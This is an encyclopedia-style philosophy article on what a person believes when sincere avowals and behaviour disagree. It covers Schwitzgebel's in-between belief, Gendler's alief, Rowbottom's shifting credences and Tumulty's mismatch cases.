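# Belief When Sincere Words and Behaviour Disagree

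## The problem and the cases that raise it

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude a person has when she regards something as true. The content can be ordinary, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 or that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025, *Belief*), and she need not be thinking about it at the time. Other people learn what she believes from what she says and how she behaves, and the two usually agree. But a person can sincerely assert something and yet act, feel and judge particular cases much as if the opposite were true. Philosophers disagree about what such a person believes, and much of the disagreement comes from different views of what a belief is.

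### Five cases

Eric Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) describes Juliet, a white American philosophy professor. She has read the research on race and intelligence critically, finds the case for equality compelling, and has often defended it sincerely. It also fits her other political views. But on the first day of each term, she cannot help thinking that some students look brighter than others, and the black students never look bright to her. An excellent essay from a black student surprises her more than one from a white or Asian student, although her black students write excellent essays just as often. The bias affects her grading and the way she runs discussions. Outside the classroom, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black job applicant is intelligent, and she expects less wit from a black cashier.

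Juliet may know all this about herself and want to change. Sometimes she makes a point of reading black students' comments generously, but nobody can stay that vigilant all day, and the effort can turn into condescension. Does she believe that the races are intellectually equal? Tumulty (2014), in *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, describes a practical case in which a first-year student from a racial minority asks an older one whether Juliet is the kind of professor who thinks white students are smarter. The older student has to give her some answer.

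One of Schwitzgebel's two other examples is Kaipeng, a convert to Stoicism. He sincerely and repeatedly judges that death is not bad, and he can recite arguments for this that he fully accepts. But he trembles on the battlefield, and not only at the prospect of pain.

Ben reads an email announcing that the bridge on his way to work will close for a month, and realises at once that he needs another route. The next day he drives towards the bridge anyway, and remembers the email when he sees the bridge. He does the same the day after. He also forgets to allow extra time, and fails to notice that the new route would take him past the dry cleaners.

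Tumulty gives the example of Frances, whose close friend Harry cares a great deal whether people remember his birthday. If someone had asked her for the date in the autumn or winter, she would have correctly said 13 April. Then work overwhelms her, and she plans nothing and doesn't call him on the day.

*Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* (Gertler 2011) describes Nick, who grew up believing that spilling salt brings bad luck unless one immediately drops a pinch over the shoulder. As an adult he dismisses this as superstition, but whenever he spills salt he still feels a sense of doom and drops the pinch. When he is in a self-destructive mood, he spills salt on purpose and skips the ritual.

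The five cases differ in how much a reminder helps. Ben and Frances fail to keep a plain fact in mind, and a reminder corrects them. A reminder does much less for Juliet, Kaipeng and Nick, who can react contrary to the proposition even while they have it clearly in mind.

### Avowal, judgement and standing belief

An avowal is a sincere first-person statement of what one believes, made aloud or in thought. Some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that nobody can sincerely assert something without believing it. On that definition, Juliet's sincerity would settle without argument that she has the egalitarian belief. Schwitzgebel therefore recommends using "sincere" in its everyday sense, though he mentions the option that a sincere speaker need only judge that what she says is true. *Meta-atheism* (Rey 2009) instead defines an insincere speaker as one who wants others to believe something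 that she consciously knows she would not avow if she were being truthful. Juliet is sincere by both standards.

An occurrent judgement is the conscious act of taking a proposition to be true at a particular moment. A dispositional belief, or standing belief, is one that a person has even while she is asleep or thinking of something else. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. She may think this consciously while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, and for the rest of the day it is a standing belief. The same contrast exists outside the study of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Corina, who runs a six-minute mile. This can be true of her while she sleeps, provided there are conditions in which she would run one.

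Gertler further distinguishes explicit from implicit dispositional belief. Most people once learned that Washington is the capital of the United States and can recall it, which makes the belief explicit. Few have ever considered whether there are bicycles on the moon, but almost anyone would quickly answer no without looking for new evidence. Gertler calls this an implicit dispositional belief, though she leaves open whether it is truly a belief. Both differ from a mere disposition to believe. If it is raining, someone sitting near a window is disposed to believe that it is, but has to look first.

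An occurrent judgement usually produces the matching dispositions. Schwitzgebel imagines hearing that John has replaced Georgia as department chair. He would immediately be ready to take questions to John, leave forms in John's box and look for him in the chair's office. Juliet has judged for years that the races are equal, but she has not acquired the matching dispositions in the same way. Whether she still believes that the races are equal depends partly on one's theory of belief.

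### Four theories of belief

According to dispositional theories, to believe something is to have the tendencies typical of someone who believes it. Gilbert Ryle's example (1949) is the belief that the ice is dangerously thin. A skater who believes this will say so and object when others deny it, but she will also skate warily, shudder and imagine accidents. Together, these tendencies are the belief's dispositional profile. Early versions of the theory focused on outward behaviour, which made it hard to account for a Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong but kept quiet. Later versions, such as Schwitzgebel's in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), include private thoughts and feelings as well as behaviour.

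A functional theory defines a belief by its typical causes and effects, much as a hard drive is defined by what it does in a computer, whatever it is made of. Looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red. A belief that an action will produce a result typically leads someone who wants that result to form an intention to act. Someone who believes a proposition will also typically assert it when conditions favour candour, and take it for granted when she deliberates. A theory that defines belief by its typical effects alone is a form of dispositionalism.

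Representationalists think of believing as having a representation with the right content in the mind. For Jerry Fodor, it was a sentence in an inner "language of thought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, thinks no more about it for several days, and then mentions it to a ten-year-old daughter during a video about molluscs. The stored representation helped to cause the remark. A representation must also be available for inference and planning in the way that beliefs are, which philosophers sometimes describe as being in the person's "belief box".

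Interpretationists, of whom Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are the best known, begin with an observer trying to make sense of someone's behaviour. In one example, Heddy boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions. An observer who knew only the physics of her movements would miss the pattern, but one who assumed she believed a hurricane might be coming would see it. Dennett holds that having the belief is simply fitting such a pattern. Both philosophers accept that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes work equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct.

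The theories overlap (Fodor was both a functionalist and a representationalist), and none of them quickly settles whether Juliet is an egalitarian in belief. She has many of an egalitarian's dispositions but lacks many others. An observer who assumed she held egalitarian beliefs would correctly predict which side she takes in a debate, but not how she grades.

### Which cases count

Tumulty first sets aside the many gaps between word and deed that stop being puzzling once an observer learns a little more. A corrupt politician who campaigns against bribery is lying. She believes in taking every bribe she can get away with, and she believes a clean reputation will help her get away with more, so her speeches fit her beliefs. In other cases the observer has missed a background belief. If Harry had badly offended Frances a few days before his birthday, and she had decided that he did not deserve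 a greeting, her silence would be no reason to doubt that she still believed his birthday was on 13 April. A person may also be only half sure of something that others took her to be certain of. Or she may hold different views in different settings and act on the relevant view in each.

Tumulty calls the cases that remain after this filter "tricky". In a mismatch case, then, what a person sincerely says and much of what they do point to opposite beliefs, and no further fact about the person resolves the puzzle.

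In the case as Tumulty intends it, Juliet now defends racial equality in good faith, and she has no special beliefs about admissions that would explain her low expectations of students of colour in the first weeks of term. Either of two changes would remove the puzzle. If all the evidence of her egalitarianism were a year old, and she had since been reading white supremacist literature and recommending it to friends, she would have changed her mind, and her conduct in class would fit her new view. If she still believed that intelligence is equal across races but also that her university admits students of colour who are poorly prepared, her low expectations would follow from that second belief, and a colleague could deplore their effects without being puzzled about what she believed. The suggestion that her view changes with the setting is harder to dismiss, and some philosophers adopt it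 as their account of what she believes.

An explanation must also fit the rest of what the person does. Another of Tumulty's characters, Colin, has agreed with his partner to share the housework equally and talks about the arrangement with pleasure, but he avoids the laundry and the dishes. Asthma triggered by cleaning products would explain this, except that he does not mind washing the car with a strongly scented detergent.

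A mismatch case takes more than one stray reaction. A filmgoer who flinches at an explosion on the screen still believes that she is safe. Schwitzgebel likewise holds that a man trembling on a high glass floor believes it will hold him, and that only a narrow range of his behaviour departs from this belief. Juliet's behaviour conflicts with what she sincerely says across a wide range of situations, including when she draws conclusions about particular students and applicants.

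Nobody can prove that a real person's case passes the filter, since that would require showing that no hidden attitude could explain it. Tumulty's real-life candidate is Mark Pierpont, who preached "conversion therapy" and later came out as gay. She observes that people who discussed his story did not treat the question of whether he had ever really believed that homosexual acts were gravely sinful as one that a few more facts would settle.

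### The possible answers

Schwitzgebel compares five answers to the question of what Juliet believes. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that she believes what she says and does not believe the opposite. Gendler attributes the rest of Juliet's behaviour to alief, her term for an automatic, associative response pattern that can drive behaviour against belief. David Hunter argues that people can believe things they judge to be false, and on his approach Juliet believes that the races are unequal. Darrell Rowbottom holds that belief can rise and fall with the context. A fourth answer, which Schwitzgebel finds in Gertler and perhaps in Fred Sommers, is that she has both beliefs. Schwitzgebel himself holds that Juliet is in between: she has part of the dispositional profile of an egalitarian, and neither "believes" nor "does not believe" is quite right.

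Tumulty divides the field by whether the question about Juliet has a determinate answer. On what she calls the Determinacy View, it does, and any behaviour the answer leaves unexplained comes from a conflict with some other state that Juliet is fully in. On the In-Between View, some attributions of belief have no determinate truth-value. Tumulty treats the shifting answer separately from her three versions of the Determinacy View, as an objection that a defender of determinate belief might raise.

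| What Juliet believes | Schwitzgebel's name for the answer | Where it falls for Tumulty | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she says | Pro-judgement view | Determinacy View: a belief in conflict with a state that is not a belief | Zimmerman, Gendler |
| The opposite of what she says | Anti-judgement view | Determinacy View: only the opposite belief is present | Hunter; Rey, on religious avowals |
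| Now one, now the other | Shifting view | An objection to the In-Between View | Rowbottom |
| Both | Contradictory belief view | Determinacy View: two conflicting beliefs | Gertler, on Nick; perhaps Sommers |
| Neither quite one nor the other | In-between view | In-Between View | Schwitzgebel, Tumulty |

Some of these placements are approximate. Schwitzgebel concedes that the philosophers he criticises were not writing about exactly his cases and could decline to extend their views to them. Gertler holds that Nick has the superstitious belief, but says only that he may also believe that salt is harmless. Schwitzgebel notes that Gertler could also be read as holding that someone like Juliet has only the belief that the races are unequal, which would move Gertler up to the second row.

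Rey is harder to classify. He hypothesises that many Western adults who know some standard science and sincerely claim to believe in God are self-deceived, and at some level believe the claim is false. Self-deception is a motivated failure to recognise or accept what one at some level believes or has good evidence for. Rey prefers to use the word "belief" for the attitude that contradicts the avowal, so he is grouped with Hunter. But he says the choice of label doesn't matter, and he allows that the same people may believe in God at some further level, which would bring him close to Gertler. Juliet may be largely free of self-deception, so his account would need some adjustment to apply to her.

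## Belief as sincere judgement, and belief that shifts with the situation

The simplest view, the pro-judgement view, takes Juliet at her word. When she thinks the matter over, she judges that the races are intellectually equal. On this view, that is what she believes, and something other than belief produces the behaviour that conflicts with it. The shifting view also gives a plain yes or no answer to whether she believes it, but lets the answer change with her situation.

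### Alief and the argument from evidence

*Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) describes an alief as a mental state that links a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act by association. Something in the person's surroundings or mind triggers it, and she may not be aware of the alief. An alief activates a response directly, whereas a belief leads to action only in combination with a desire. *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (Gendler, 2008) describes an alief more simply as an innate or habitual tendency to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way.

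In one of Gendler's examples, a visitor to the Skywalk, a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, knows how strong the glass is and sincerely says that it will hold, but still trembles, sweats and wants to get off. Gendler holds that the visitor believes the walkway is safe and has an alief that conflicts with this belief. Tumulty suggests what Juliet's alief might contain when she talks with a black student: "Different from me; not smart; don't take seriously". On this account, Juliet has one belief about race and intelligence, so nobody has to accuse her of contradicting herself.

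Why not call the alief a belief too? Gendler's answer concerns evidence. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. A state is a belief only if it responds to evidence in the right way.
2. In cases like the Skywalk, only the state behind the person's assertions and conscious judgements responds in that way.
3. So only that state is a belief.

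Alief explains the trembling. Gendler thinks aliefs change as habits change, and not simply because the evidence has changed.

In support of the first premise, Gendler holds that a person's beliefs are open to "immediate revision" whenever her total evidence changes. If the staff at the Skywalk announced that the glass had cracked, the visitor would immediately stop believing that it was safe. Hearing that the glass is sound does not stop the trembling, however, which illustrates the second premise. Juliet likewise formed her view of race from the research, but she is still surprised when black students write excellent essays.

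### Do habits ignore evidence?

Schwitzgebel thinks this contrast is overdrawn. When he starts parking in a new place, he soon sets off in the right direction after work, sometimes without any further conscious thought. Someone who learns that "LOL" means "laughing out loud", not "lots of love", starts to react differently to messages containing it.

Marley-Payne examines what "the right way" in the first premise could mean. If a belief had to respond to all the evidence, many sincere assertions would not express beliefs. Bob, a baseball fielder, cannot say where a ball will land even while he watches it and runs to the right spot. If a belief had to respond systematically to evidence, Sam, a teenager, would not count as believing his own claim that he can get a good job without much work. He would change his mind if his friends told him that the job market had changed, but not if his family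 did. Immediate revision cannot be the test either, because Thomas, who is studying set theory, has to read a watertight proof several times before he accepts that there are different sizes of infinity.

The remaining possibility is that a belief must respond to some evidence, but many habits do too. Bob's running adjusts to the flight of the ball. The Skywalk visitor might stop trembling after jumping up and down and seeing the glass hold. Ben turns round when he sees a diversion sign, and may lose the habit after a few wasted trips.

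Schwitzgebel expects that Juliet's reactions would change too if she met enough brilliant black people, and some studies of implicit bias support this. He also doubts that her considered judgement is as open to evidence as Gendler's argument requires. That judgement belongs to a wider set of liberal values, and he suspects that many liberals would be very slow to abandon it even given good evidence against it. Reflection also does not always bring people closer to the evidence. Marley-Payne cites a 1999 experiment in which Halberstadt and Levine asked basketball experts to predict the result of a game. Those who had to analyse their reasons beforehand made less accurate predictions.

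A comparative version of Gendler's claim could still be true. In a commentary on Marley-Payne's paper, Schwitzgebel allows that considered judgements may still respond to evidence much more than habits do, though he thinks defenders now need to say how. But a difference of degree would not by itself explain why considered judgements are beliefs and habits are not.

Some defenders appeal to inference instead. Neil Levy argues that implicit attitudes take part in too few reasonable inferences to be beliefs, and calls them "patchy endorsements". Marley-Payne replies that the beliefs people can state are patchy too. Many people cannot think of a four-letter English word ending in "-eny", though they can spell "deny" when asked. Ben's mistaken assumption about the bridge, however, combines readily with his other information. If he wants a bagel on the way, he will change his route to pass the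 deli.

Using judgement to separate Juliet's belief from her bias is also difficult because her judgements reflect both. She judges that the races are equal, but she also judges that a particular student is not very bright. In another commentary on Marley-Payne's paper, Keith Frankish adds that her egalitarian view can guide her actions as well as her speech, since she might campaign for fair grading rules and willingly follow them. Counting only considered judgements may not remove the difficulty, because Juliet might consider an essay carefully and still underrate it.

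### Is alief a new kind of state?

Eric Mandelbaum's "Against Alief" (2013) raises a dilemma about what aliefs contain. If an alief can have a proposition as its content, such as that this student is not clever, it is hard to see how it differs from a belief or some other familiar state. If it contains only associations, so that the thought of a black student merely brings to mind the thought of low ability, Mandelbaum argues that it cannot explain the behaviour for which Gendler introduced alief. Either way, there is no reason to add a new kind of state to psychology. As Tumulty notes, Mandelbaum proposes conflicting beliefs instead.

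Hiring decisions show why association alone may not explain bias. An employer may reject a CV because of the applicant's name. Marley-Payne observes that this reaction seems to depend on background beliefs about which names are typical of which races. If so, the bias draws on other information much as a belief would.

Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. Defenders of the pro-judgement view could give up alief and explain Juliet's conduct by a fear, a desire or something she imagines. They could not accept Mandelbaum's own explanation, because it attributes to Juliet a second belief that contradicts the first.

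### Zimmerman's argument from praise and criticism

Zimmerman starts from how people respond to one another's beliefs. In his example, someone absent-mindedly takes the rubbish to where the bin used to be. As Schwitzgebel reports the argument, it would be wrong to belittle this person as ignorant or to try to persuade her by argument that the bin has moved. Those responses would suit someone who believed the bin was still there. Since they don't suit her, she does not believe it, and her mistake must have another source.

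The argument fits Ben well, since he needs a reminder, and a lecture on the evidence that the bridge is closed would be absurd. But Schwitzgebel points out that other responses to false belief seem appropriate. Ben can criticise himself afterwards for stupidly thinking that the bridge was open. Kaipeng's fellow Stoics can accuse him of a muddled attitude to death. A good argument for racial equality, presented at the right moment, might interrupt one of Juliet's biased reactions.

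Similarly, Juliet deserves only some of the praise that a belief in racial equality would earn. She deserves credit for assessing the research well, but not for having deep egalitarian convictions. Zimmerman's argument therefore gives a reason to deny that she simply believes the races are unequal, but it does not show that she simply believes they are equal.

### The practical case against "intellectualism"

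Schwitzgebel also has a practical objection. Philosophers can agree about how Juliet speaks and acts and still disagree about whether to call her judgement a belief. He thinks they should then ask which use of the word serves them better. If sincere judgement were enough for belief, a person could reach the right opinion about race or sex and conclude that her beliefs were in order, without looking at how she treats anyone. Using himself as an example, he says that family matters more to him than work, but he leaves home early, returns late, and is more elated by his growing prestige than by his son's successes at school.

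In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2017) develops this into a general case against intellectualism, his term for the view that sincerely endorsing a proposition on reflection is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. He prefers a "pragmatic" approach, which also requires a person to generally live as though the proposition were true.

His main example is Daniel, a graduate student who passionately maintains that low-paid workers deserve at least as much respect as well-paid professionals. Daniel votes accordingly and makes a point of tipping generously. But he has to work at being respectful, and he often sounds condescending. He tells a man clearing tables at a diner that the job is just as valuable as writing philosophy, and it sounds false to both of them. Daniel would usually see nothing wrong with a well-dressed man in a shop interrupting a poorly dressed customer,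 but he would find the reverse rude.

Schwitzgebel argues that because "belief" is central to the philosophy of mind, action, knowledge, language and religion, it should name the most important thing that it could plausibly name. He takes this to be a person's overall pattern of action, thought and feeling, and suggests "judgement" for what she endorses on reflection. He adds that using "belief" this way expresses the value people place on how others live, keeps philosophers' attention on the larger pattern, and obliges anyone who wonders what she believes to examine her conduct. He describes these three supporting reasons as conjectural, and says that the argument could survive without one or perhaps two of them.

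Gendler, Zimmerman and Karen Jones have all raised with Schwitzgebel the worry that someone like Daniel may become angry and stop listening if he is told that he doesn't really believe in equal respect. It might work better to tell him that of course he believes in it, and then point out the reactions that don't fit. Schwitzgebel regards this as an open empirical question, since some studies support a gentle approach and others support frank confrontation. Marley-Payne adds that the people whom Daniel or Juliet treats badly also have an interest in how these cases are described. They may find it easier to organise against discrimination if they can describe it as the product of discriminatory beliefs.

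Another reply is that philosophers could keep the word "belief" for judgement and pay more attention to everything else. Schwitzgebel thinks this is probably what Gendler intended by introducing alief. He has no objection in principle, but guesses that philosophers would change their focus faster if belief required more than endorsement. His practical argument depends on that guess, at least against someone who shares his concern with behaviour.

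Schwitzgebel also admits that his proposal has a drawback. When people ask Daniel whether he believes that the working poor deserve equal respect, they usually want to know his opinion, which he can give by saying "yes". Answering "it's complicated" would mislead them. Under the proposal, Daniel might have to speak of his judgements instead of his beliefs, or listeners might have to interpret "I believe" as a report of a judgement.

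Zimmerman has since moved some way towards the emphasis on action. Jackman (2020), in *No Hope for the Evidentialist*, thinks the subtitle of Zimmerman's book *Belief: A Pragmatic Picture* fits. According to Schwitzgebel, Zimmerman argues in a 2016 manuscript with a similar title that animals that cannot speak have beliefs, and that believers need not be able to assert what they believe. But he still gives priority to attentive, self-controlled behaviour over spontaneous reactions, so on his view people like Daniel still believe what they endorse.

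### Confidence that changes with the situation

On the shifting view, Juliet's speeches and her grading can each reflect what she believes at the time. The view relies on degrees of belief, or credences, which measure how confident someone is that a proposition is true, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). On the version that Rowbottom uses, a person believes a proposition when her credence in it is above some threshold.

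Ben's case shows how this works. The credences below are invented for illustration, with the threshold set at 0.75.

| Moment | Credence that the bridge is closed | What Ben believes |
|---|---:|---|
| He reads the email | 0.95 | It is closed |
| He drives to work the next day | 0.20 | It is open |
| He sees the closed bridge | 0.99 | It is closed |
| He drives to work the day after | 0.20 | It is open |

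Suppose, again for illustration, that the old route takes 20 minutes if the bridge is open and 50 if Ben has to turn back, while the new route always takes 35. With a credence of 0.20 that the bridge is closed, he should expect the old route to take 0.80 × 20 + 0.20 × 50 = 26 minutes, so it makes sense to choose it. With a credence of 0.95, the expected time is 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 50 = 48.5 minutes, and he should take the new route. His words and his driving each fit his confidence at the time. But these calculations don't show why his confidence fell, since he has learned nothing to suggest that the bridge has reopened.

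In *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, Rowbottom describes two ways that degrees of belief can shift. In one, a person's information changes. She has many conditional degrees of belief at once, each of which is her confidence in a claim given certain background information, and the active one is the one that matches her current information. For example, someone working in an office may be confident that nobody is outside the door. When she hears a knock, a different conditional degree of belief becomes active, and she is confident that somebody is there.

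Rowbottom applies this to Kaipeng, choosing numbers for illustration. Let p be the proposition that death is bad, and r the proposition that death is imminent. Kaipeng's D(p | r) is 0.9, and his D(p | not-r) is 0.1. In the barracks he is confident that death is not bad, and says so. On the battlefield he infers that death is imminent, his active degree of belief in p becomes 0.9, and he trembles. The shift is not ideally rational, because the nearness of death is no evidence that death is bad. Kaipeng may not expect it, because people can be wrong about how confident they would be in circumstances they have not yet faced. Ben's lapse could be a shift of this kind if he stops using the information in the email as he drives.

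The other mechanism involves no new information. A change in someone's mood, fears or desires can alter the value of D(p | b) while b stays the same. The noise, smoke and stench of the battlefield might frighten Kaipeng and directly raise his confidence that death is bad. Rowbottom finds a clearer example in Schwitzgebel's earlier work. Antonio feels certain at the birth of a child that God is involved, but the idea seems foolish to him when the church gossips have invaded his house. His confidence in God's existence may be highest when he feels wonder, lower when calm, and lowest when irritated.

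The threshold for belief may also change. In the barracks, Kaipeng may care only about whether the Stoic arguments are good. On the battlefield, a mistake about death could have serious consequences for him, and he may come to regard the same arguments as insufficient. He could then stop believing that death is not bad, even if his confidence in that claim had not changed.

### What Juliet believes while mowing the lawn

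Schwitzgebel's main objection is that the shifting view leaves a person's overall attitude undescribed. Suppose Juliet is mowing the lawn and thinking about nothing to do with race. She still seems to have a belief about racial equality, since people keep their beliefs when they turn to other things. But if her belief depends on whether she is debating or grading, it is unclear which belief she has while mowing.

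Rowbottom replies that her confidence need not change whenever her activity does. It may stay the same while she mows, washes the dishes and sleeps, and shift only when something specific triggers a change, such as meeting or imagining a black student. In that case, there can be a definite answer about what she believes while mowing. For someone like Antonio, whose confidence varies with his mood, Rowbottom suggests that people usually report how confident he is when calm.

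This answers the question about the lawn, but the calm value may not be what others need to know. A student choosing a class wants to know what happens when Juliet meets black students. To answer her, we would have to describe how Juliet's confidence changes with the circumstances. That comes close to Schwitzgebel's recommendation to describe Juliet's dispositions in more detail. Rowbottom himself notes that a conditional degree of belief can be understood as the confidence a person is disposed to have, given certain information.

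Schwitzgebel accepts some shifting. When Ben reads the email, all his dispositions may align for a moment, so that he fully believes the bridge is closed, and then diverge again. In comments on Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Against Intellectualism about Belief*, he says much the same about Antonio, who may believe in God on Sunday and lapse into implicit atheism on Monday. Whether Antonio believes depends on the length of the period in question. Over the longer period, Schwitzgebel still considers him an in-between case.

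### Both responses at once

A change in belief over time cannot explain a conflict that occurs at a single time. Schwitzgebel imagines Juliet grading a black student's essay on intellectual equality. She undervalues the essay because she is biased, while sincerely judging that its conclusion is true. Neither a high nor a low credence in equality would fit both her judgement and her grading.

Rowbottom offers two explanations. The first is that Juliet may be wrong about her own confidence. He follows the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who held that the strength of a belief is the extent to which a person would act on it, not a feeling she can observe. People often misjudge how they would act. Many imagine they would step in to stop a violent crime in public, though studies of bystanders suggest that few do. So Juliet may think she is confident that the races are equal when her actual credence is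 quite low.

This would explain the grading. But if Juliet's credence is below the threshold while she sincerely judges that the races are equal, then she does not believe what she says at that moment. The shifting view was attractive because it allowed both her words and her conduct to express her beliefs, but in this case her words do not.

The second explanation is that her confidence may fluctuate too quickly for anyone to notice. Rowbottom compares confidence with speed, which physicists can measure only over some stretch of time, however short. Juliet could switch back and forth while she reads. He concedes that fast switching would be extremely hard to distinguish from a stable mixture of dispositions. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, but it also means that Juliet's behaviour gives little reason to prefer it.

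Rowbottom argues only that shifting is a serious possibility in cases like these, which is a weaker claim than his critics suppose. He accepts that other explanations may be right for some of them. If pressed, he would say that shifting is the best explanation when a person's information or emotional state changes greatly. That makes Kaipeng's move from the barracks to the battlefield a good candidate and Juliet at her desk with the essay a poor one.

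### Tumulty's dilemma

Tumulty raises a different problem by asking whether shifting beliefs could explain a mismatch case at all. Some people sincerely say "This is my favourite season" at the start of every season. Listeners can accept that such a person prefers spring in spring and autumn in autumn, even if they expected her to have a single favourite. Once they assign each preference to its own time, her words and behaviour fit together. She may be inconsistent over the year, but nobody is puzzled about her attitude on a given day.

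Other beliefs are harder to divide in this way. Suppose someone seems to believe in some situations, but not in others, that milk sold in shops is usually safe to drink. Unless her circumstances are very unusual, people will wonder whether she understands "usually" or "safe", and whether she fully has the belief in any situation. Tumulty would call her an in-between case.

If the person fully has a belief in each context and acts on it there, the apparent mismatch between her words and behaviour disappears. If she does not fully have a belief in each context, she is not shifting between full beliefs. Tumulty accepts that the first kind of case may be common, and suggests that it includes the philosopher H. H. Price's religious "half-believer", who seems to be a theist on Sundays but not during the week.

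A defender of shifting can welcome that part of the dilemma, since an explanation should remove the puzzle. Rowbottom objects to describing Juliet from the outset as someone whose dispositions never change, because this would exclude his view by stipulation. The same objection applies to counting a case as a mismatch only if shifting cannot resolve it. Still, the dilemma limits shifting to explaining cases where each context has its own settled belief, but Juliet's egalitarian judgement and biased grading can occur in the same context.

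### Low confidence and in-between belief

A steady credence near 0.5 would not capture Juliet's condition, because being unsure whether something is true is different from being in between believing it and not believing it. Tumulty points out that someone can determinately believe that a proposition has a 25 per cent chance of being true. If such a person says so, hedges her plans and bets accordingly, her behaviour is not puzzling. Observers who had assumed that she was certain would only need to correct their estimate of her confidence.

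An imaginary colleague of Juliet's whose credence in racial equality is 0.5 would express doubt in debates, whereas Juliet argues for equality without hesitation. Giving Juliet a lower credence would fit her grading but make her arguments harder to explain, and a higher one would do the reverse. An intermediate number would fit neither. Schwitzgebel holds that a single number is often inadequate, partly because people can have or lack the dispositions typical of a belief in many different combinations.

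Words and behaviour can also disagree about degrees of belief. Tumulty imagines a normally cautious and frugal woman who says she has little confidence in a proposition, then bets her life savings on a scheme that will succeed only if the proposition is true. Her words indicate a low credence and her bet a high one, which leaves open how confident she is.

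## In-between belief

Schwitzgebel's own answer, that Juliet is in between believing and not believing, depends on an account of which dispositions go with a belief and how to describe people who have only some of them.

### The dispositional profile

A disposition is a tendency to do or undergo something under certain conditions. Salt's solubility, for example, is its tendency to dissolve in water. Solubility has a single "track", in Ryle's terms, but a belief has many, so his skater who believes the ice is thin tends both to skate warily and to warn others. Ruth Marcus and David Hunter instead treat believing as one very broad disposition, roughly to act as if the proposition were true. Schwitzgebel points out that both accounts have to deal with people who act like believers in only some respects.

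In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) divides the dispositions into three kinds. Suppose Joe believes there is beer in his fridge. His behavioural dispositions include saying so when asked and going to the fridge when he wants a beer. His phenomenal dispositions, which concern what he would feel, include being surprised if he opens the fridge and finds none. His cognitive dispositions include drawing conclusions from the belief, such as that there is beer in the house.

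A belief's profile consists of the dispositions people would readily associate with it. Most people could say how someone who believed that Ed's bowling ball was stuffed with custard would behave, though they have never considered the matter. Some dispositions are more central than others, but no single one is necessary or sufficient for having the belief. Even silent assent is not enough, because people sometimes assent to sentences they don't really understand.

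On this account, to believe something is to match the belief's profile closely enough and in the right respects. Schwitzgebel compares this with having a personality trait. A hot-tempered man gets angry at small provocations and is slow to calm down after a quarrel, and being hot-tempered is just fitting this pattern.

### When a failure doesn't count

People who have a belief often fail to show a disposition that goes with it. Ryle's skater might not warn the others on the ice because the sun keeps him from seeing them, or because he would enjoy watching them fall through. If Joe is stingy, he may not offer his guest a beer, or even admit that he has any. Schwitzgebel calls such circumstances excusing conditions. An excused failure does not count at all against the claim that the person has the belief.

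Suppose a guest asks for a beer and Joe says he has none. He has understood the question, does not mean to lie, and is under no outside pressure. We would naturally conclude that he doesn't realise the beer is there. He will then probably depart from the profile in other ways too, whereas the stingy Joe departs from it only while a visitor who might want a beer is around.

This suggests a general rule that a failure is excused when it stays within narrow limits. Schwitzgebel thinks this rule only restates what people already mean by saying that a disposition holds "other things being equal". He relies instead on informed judgement about how widely the person is likely to depart from the pattern and how much those departures matter. Some conditions only partly excuse a failure. If Joe knows that his fridge is full of Budweiser but does not think Budweiser is a beer, it is unclear whether he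 believes there is beer in the fridge.

### The argument that "believes" is vague

Schwitzgebel's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To believe a proposition is to have enough of its dispositional profile.
2. Excuses have limits, so they cannot cover every failure to show a disposition in the profile.
3. So some people have only part of a profile.
4. No sharp line separates the people who have enough of it from those who don't.
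5. So "believes" is a vague word, and in some cases it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply.

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, supports premise 1 with a thought experiment. A future brain scanner finds a sentence in Andi's mind that means giraffes are born six feet tall and is stored as a belief would be. But Andi would say that newborn giraffes are probably no more than three feet tall, and she would be astonished if a zookeeper told her otherwise. Nothing excuses these reactions. Schwitzgebel thinks it obvious that she does not believe giraffes are born six feet tall, despite the scanner's finding.

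A representationalist can reply that a sentence with so little influence on Andi is not stored as a belief. Schwitzgebel would then ask for the largest gap between storage and dispositions that the theory allows, and he bets that even with that gap, people would do better to classify by the dispositions. We also learn little about Juliet from Andi's case, because a representationalist who thinks that Juliet's mind stores a racist belief can point to its influence on her grading.

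Premise 2 is hard to deny. Without limits on excuses, someone could keep calling a vase fragile however many falls it survived. But it leaves open where the limits are. Gendler might say that Juliet's aliefs interfere with her egalitarian belief and so excuse her. Schwitzgebel's rough test is to reject an excuse that would make the generalisation useless. An excuse for Juliet would have to cover her seminars, her marking, her hiring decisions and her trips to the shop, and the claim that she believes in equality would then be little use for predicting anything except what she says.

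Step 3 also requires that people sometimes have much of a profile without the rest, and ordinary cases show that they do. Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. But she correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun when the anarchist is a man, and she would withdraw the rule if she thought of the word. A child revising for a history test remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but is not sure whether they were refugees, warriors or Native Americans.

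Forgetting illustrates premise 4. After Schwitzgebel moved away from Berkeley, he could at first recite his old telephone number easily. Later he needed some effort, and then a prompt. He expects that one day he will only be able to pick it out from a list, and eventually not even that. The belief does not obviously end at any stage. Some philosophers of vagueness hold that even "tall" has an exact cut-off, which nobody can know, and they could say the same of "believes". They would still have to accept that knowing all about a person's dispositions may not tell us which side of the cut-off she is on.

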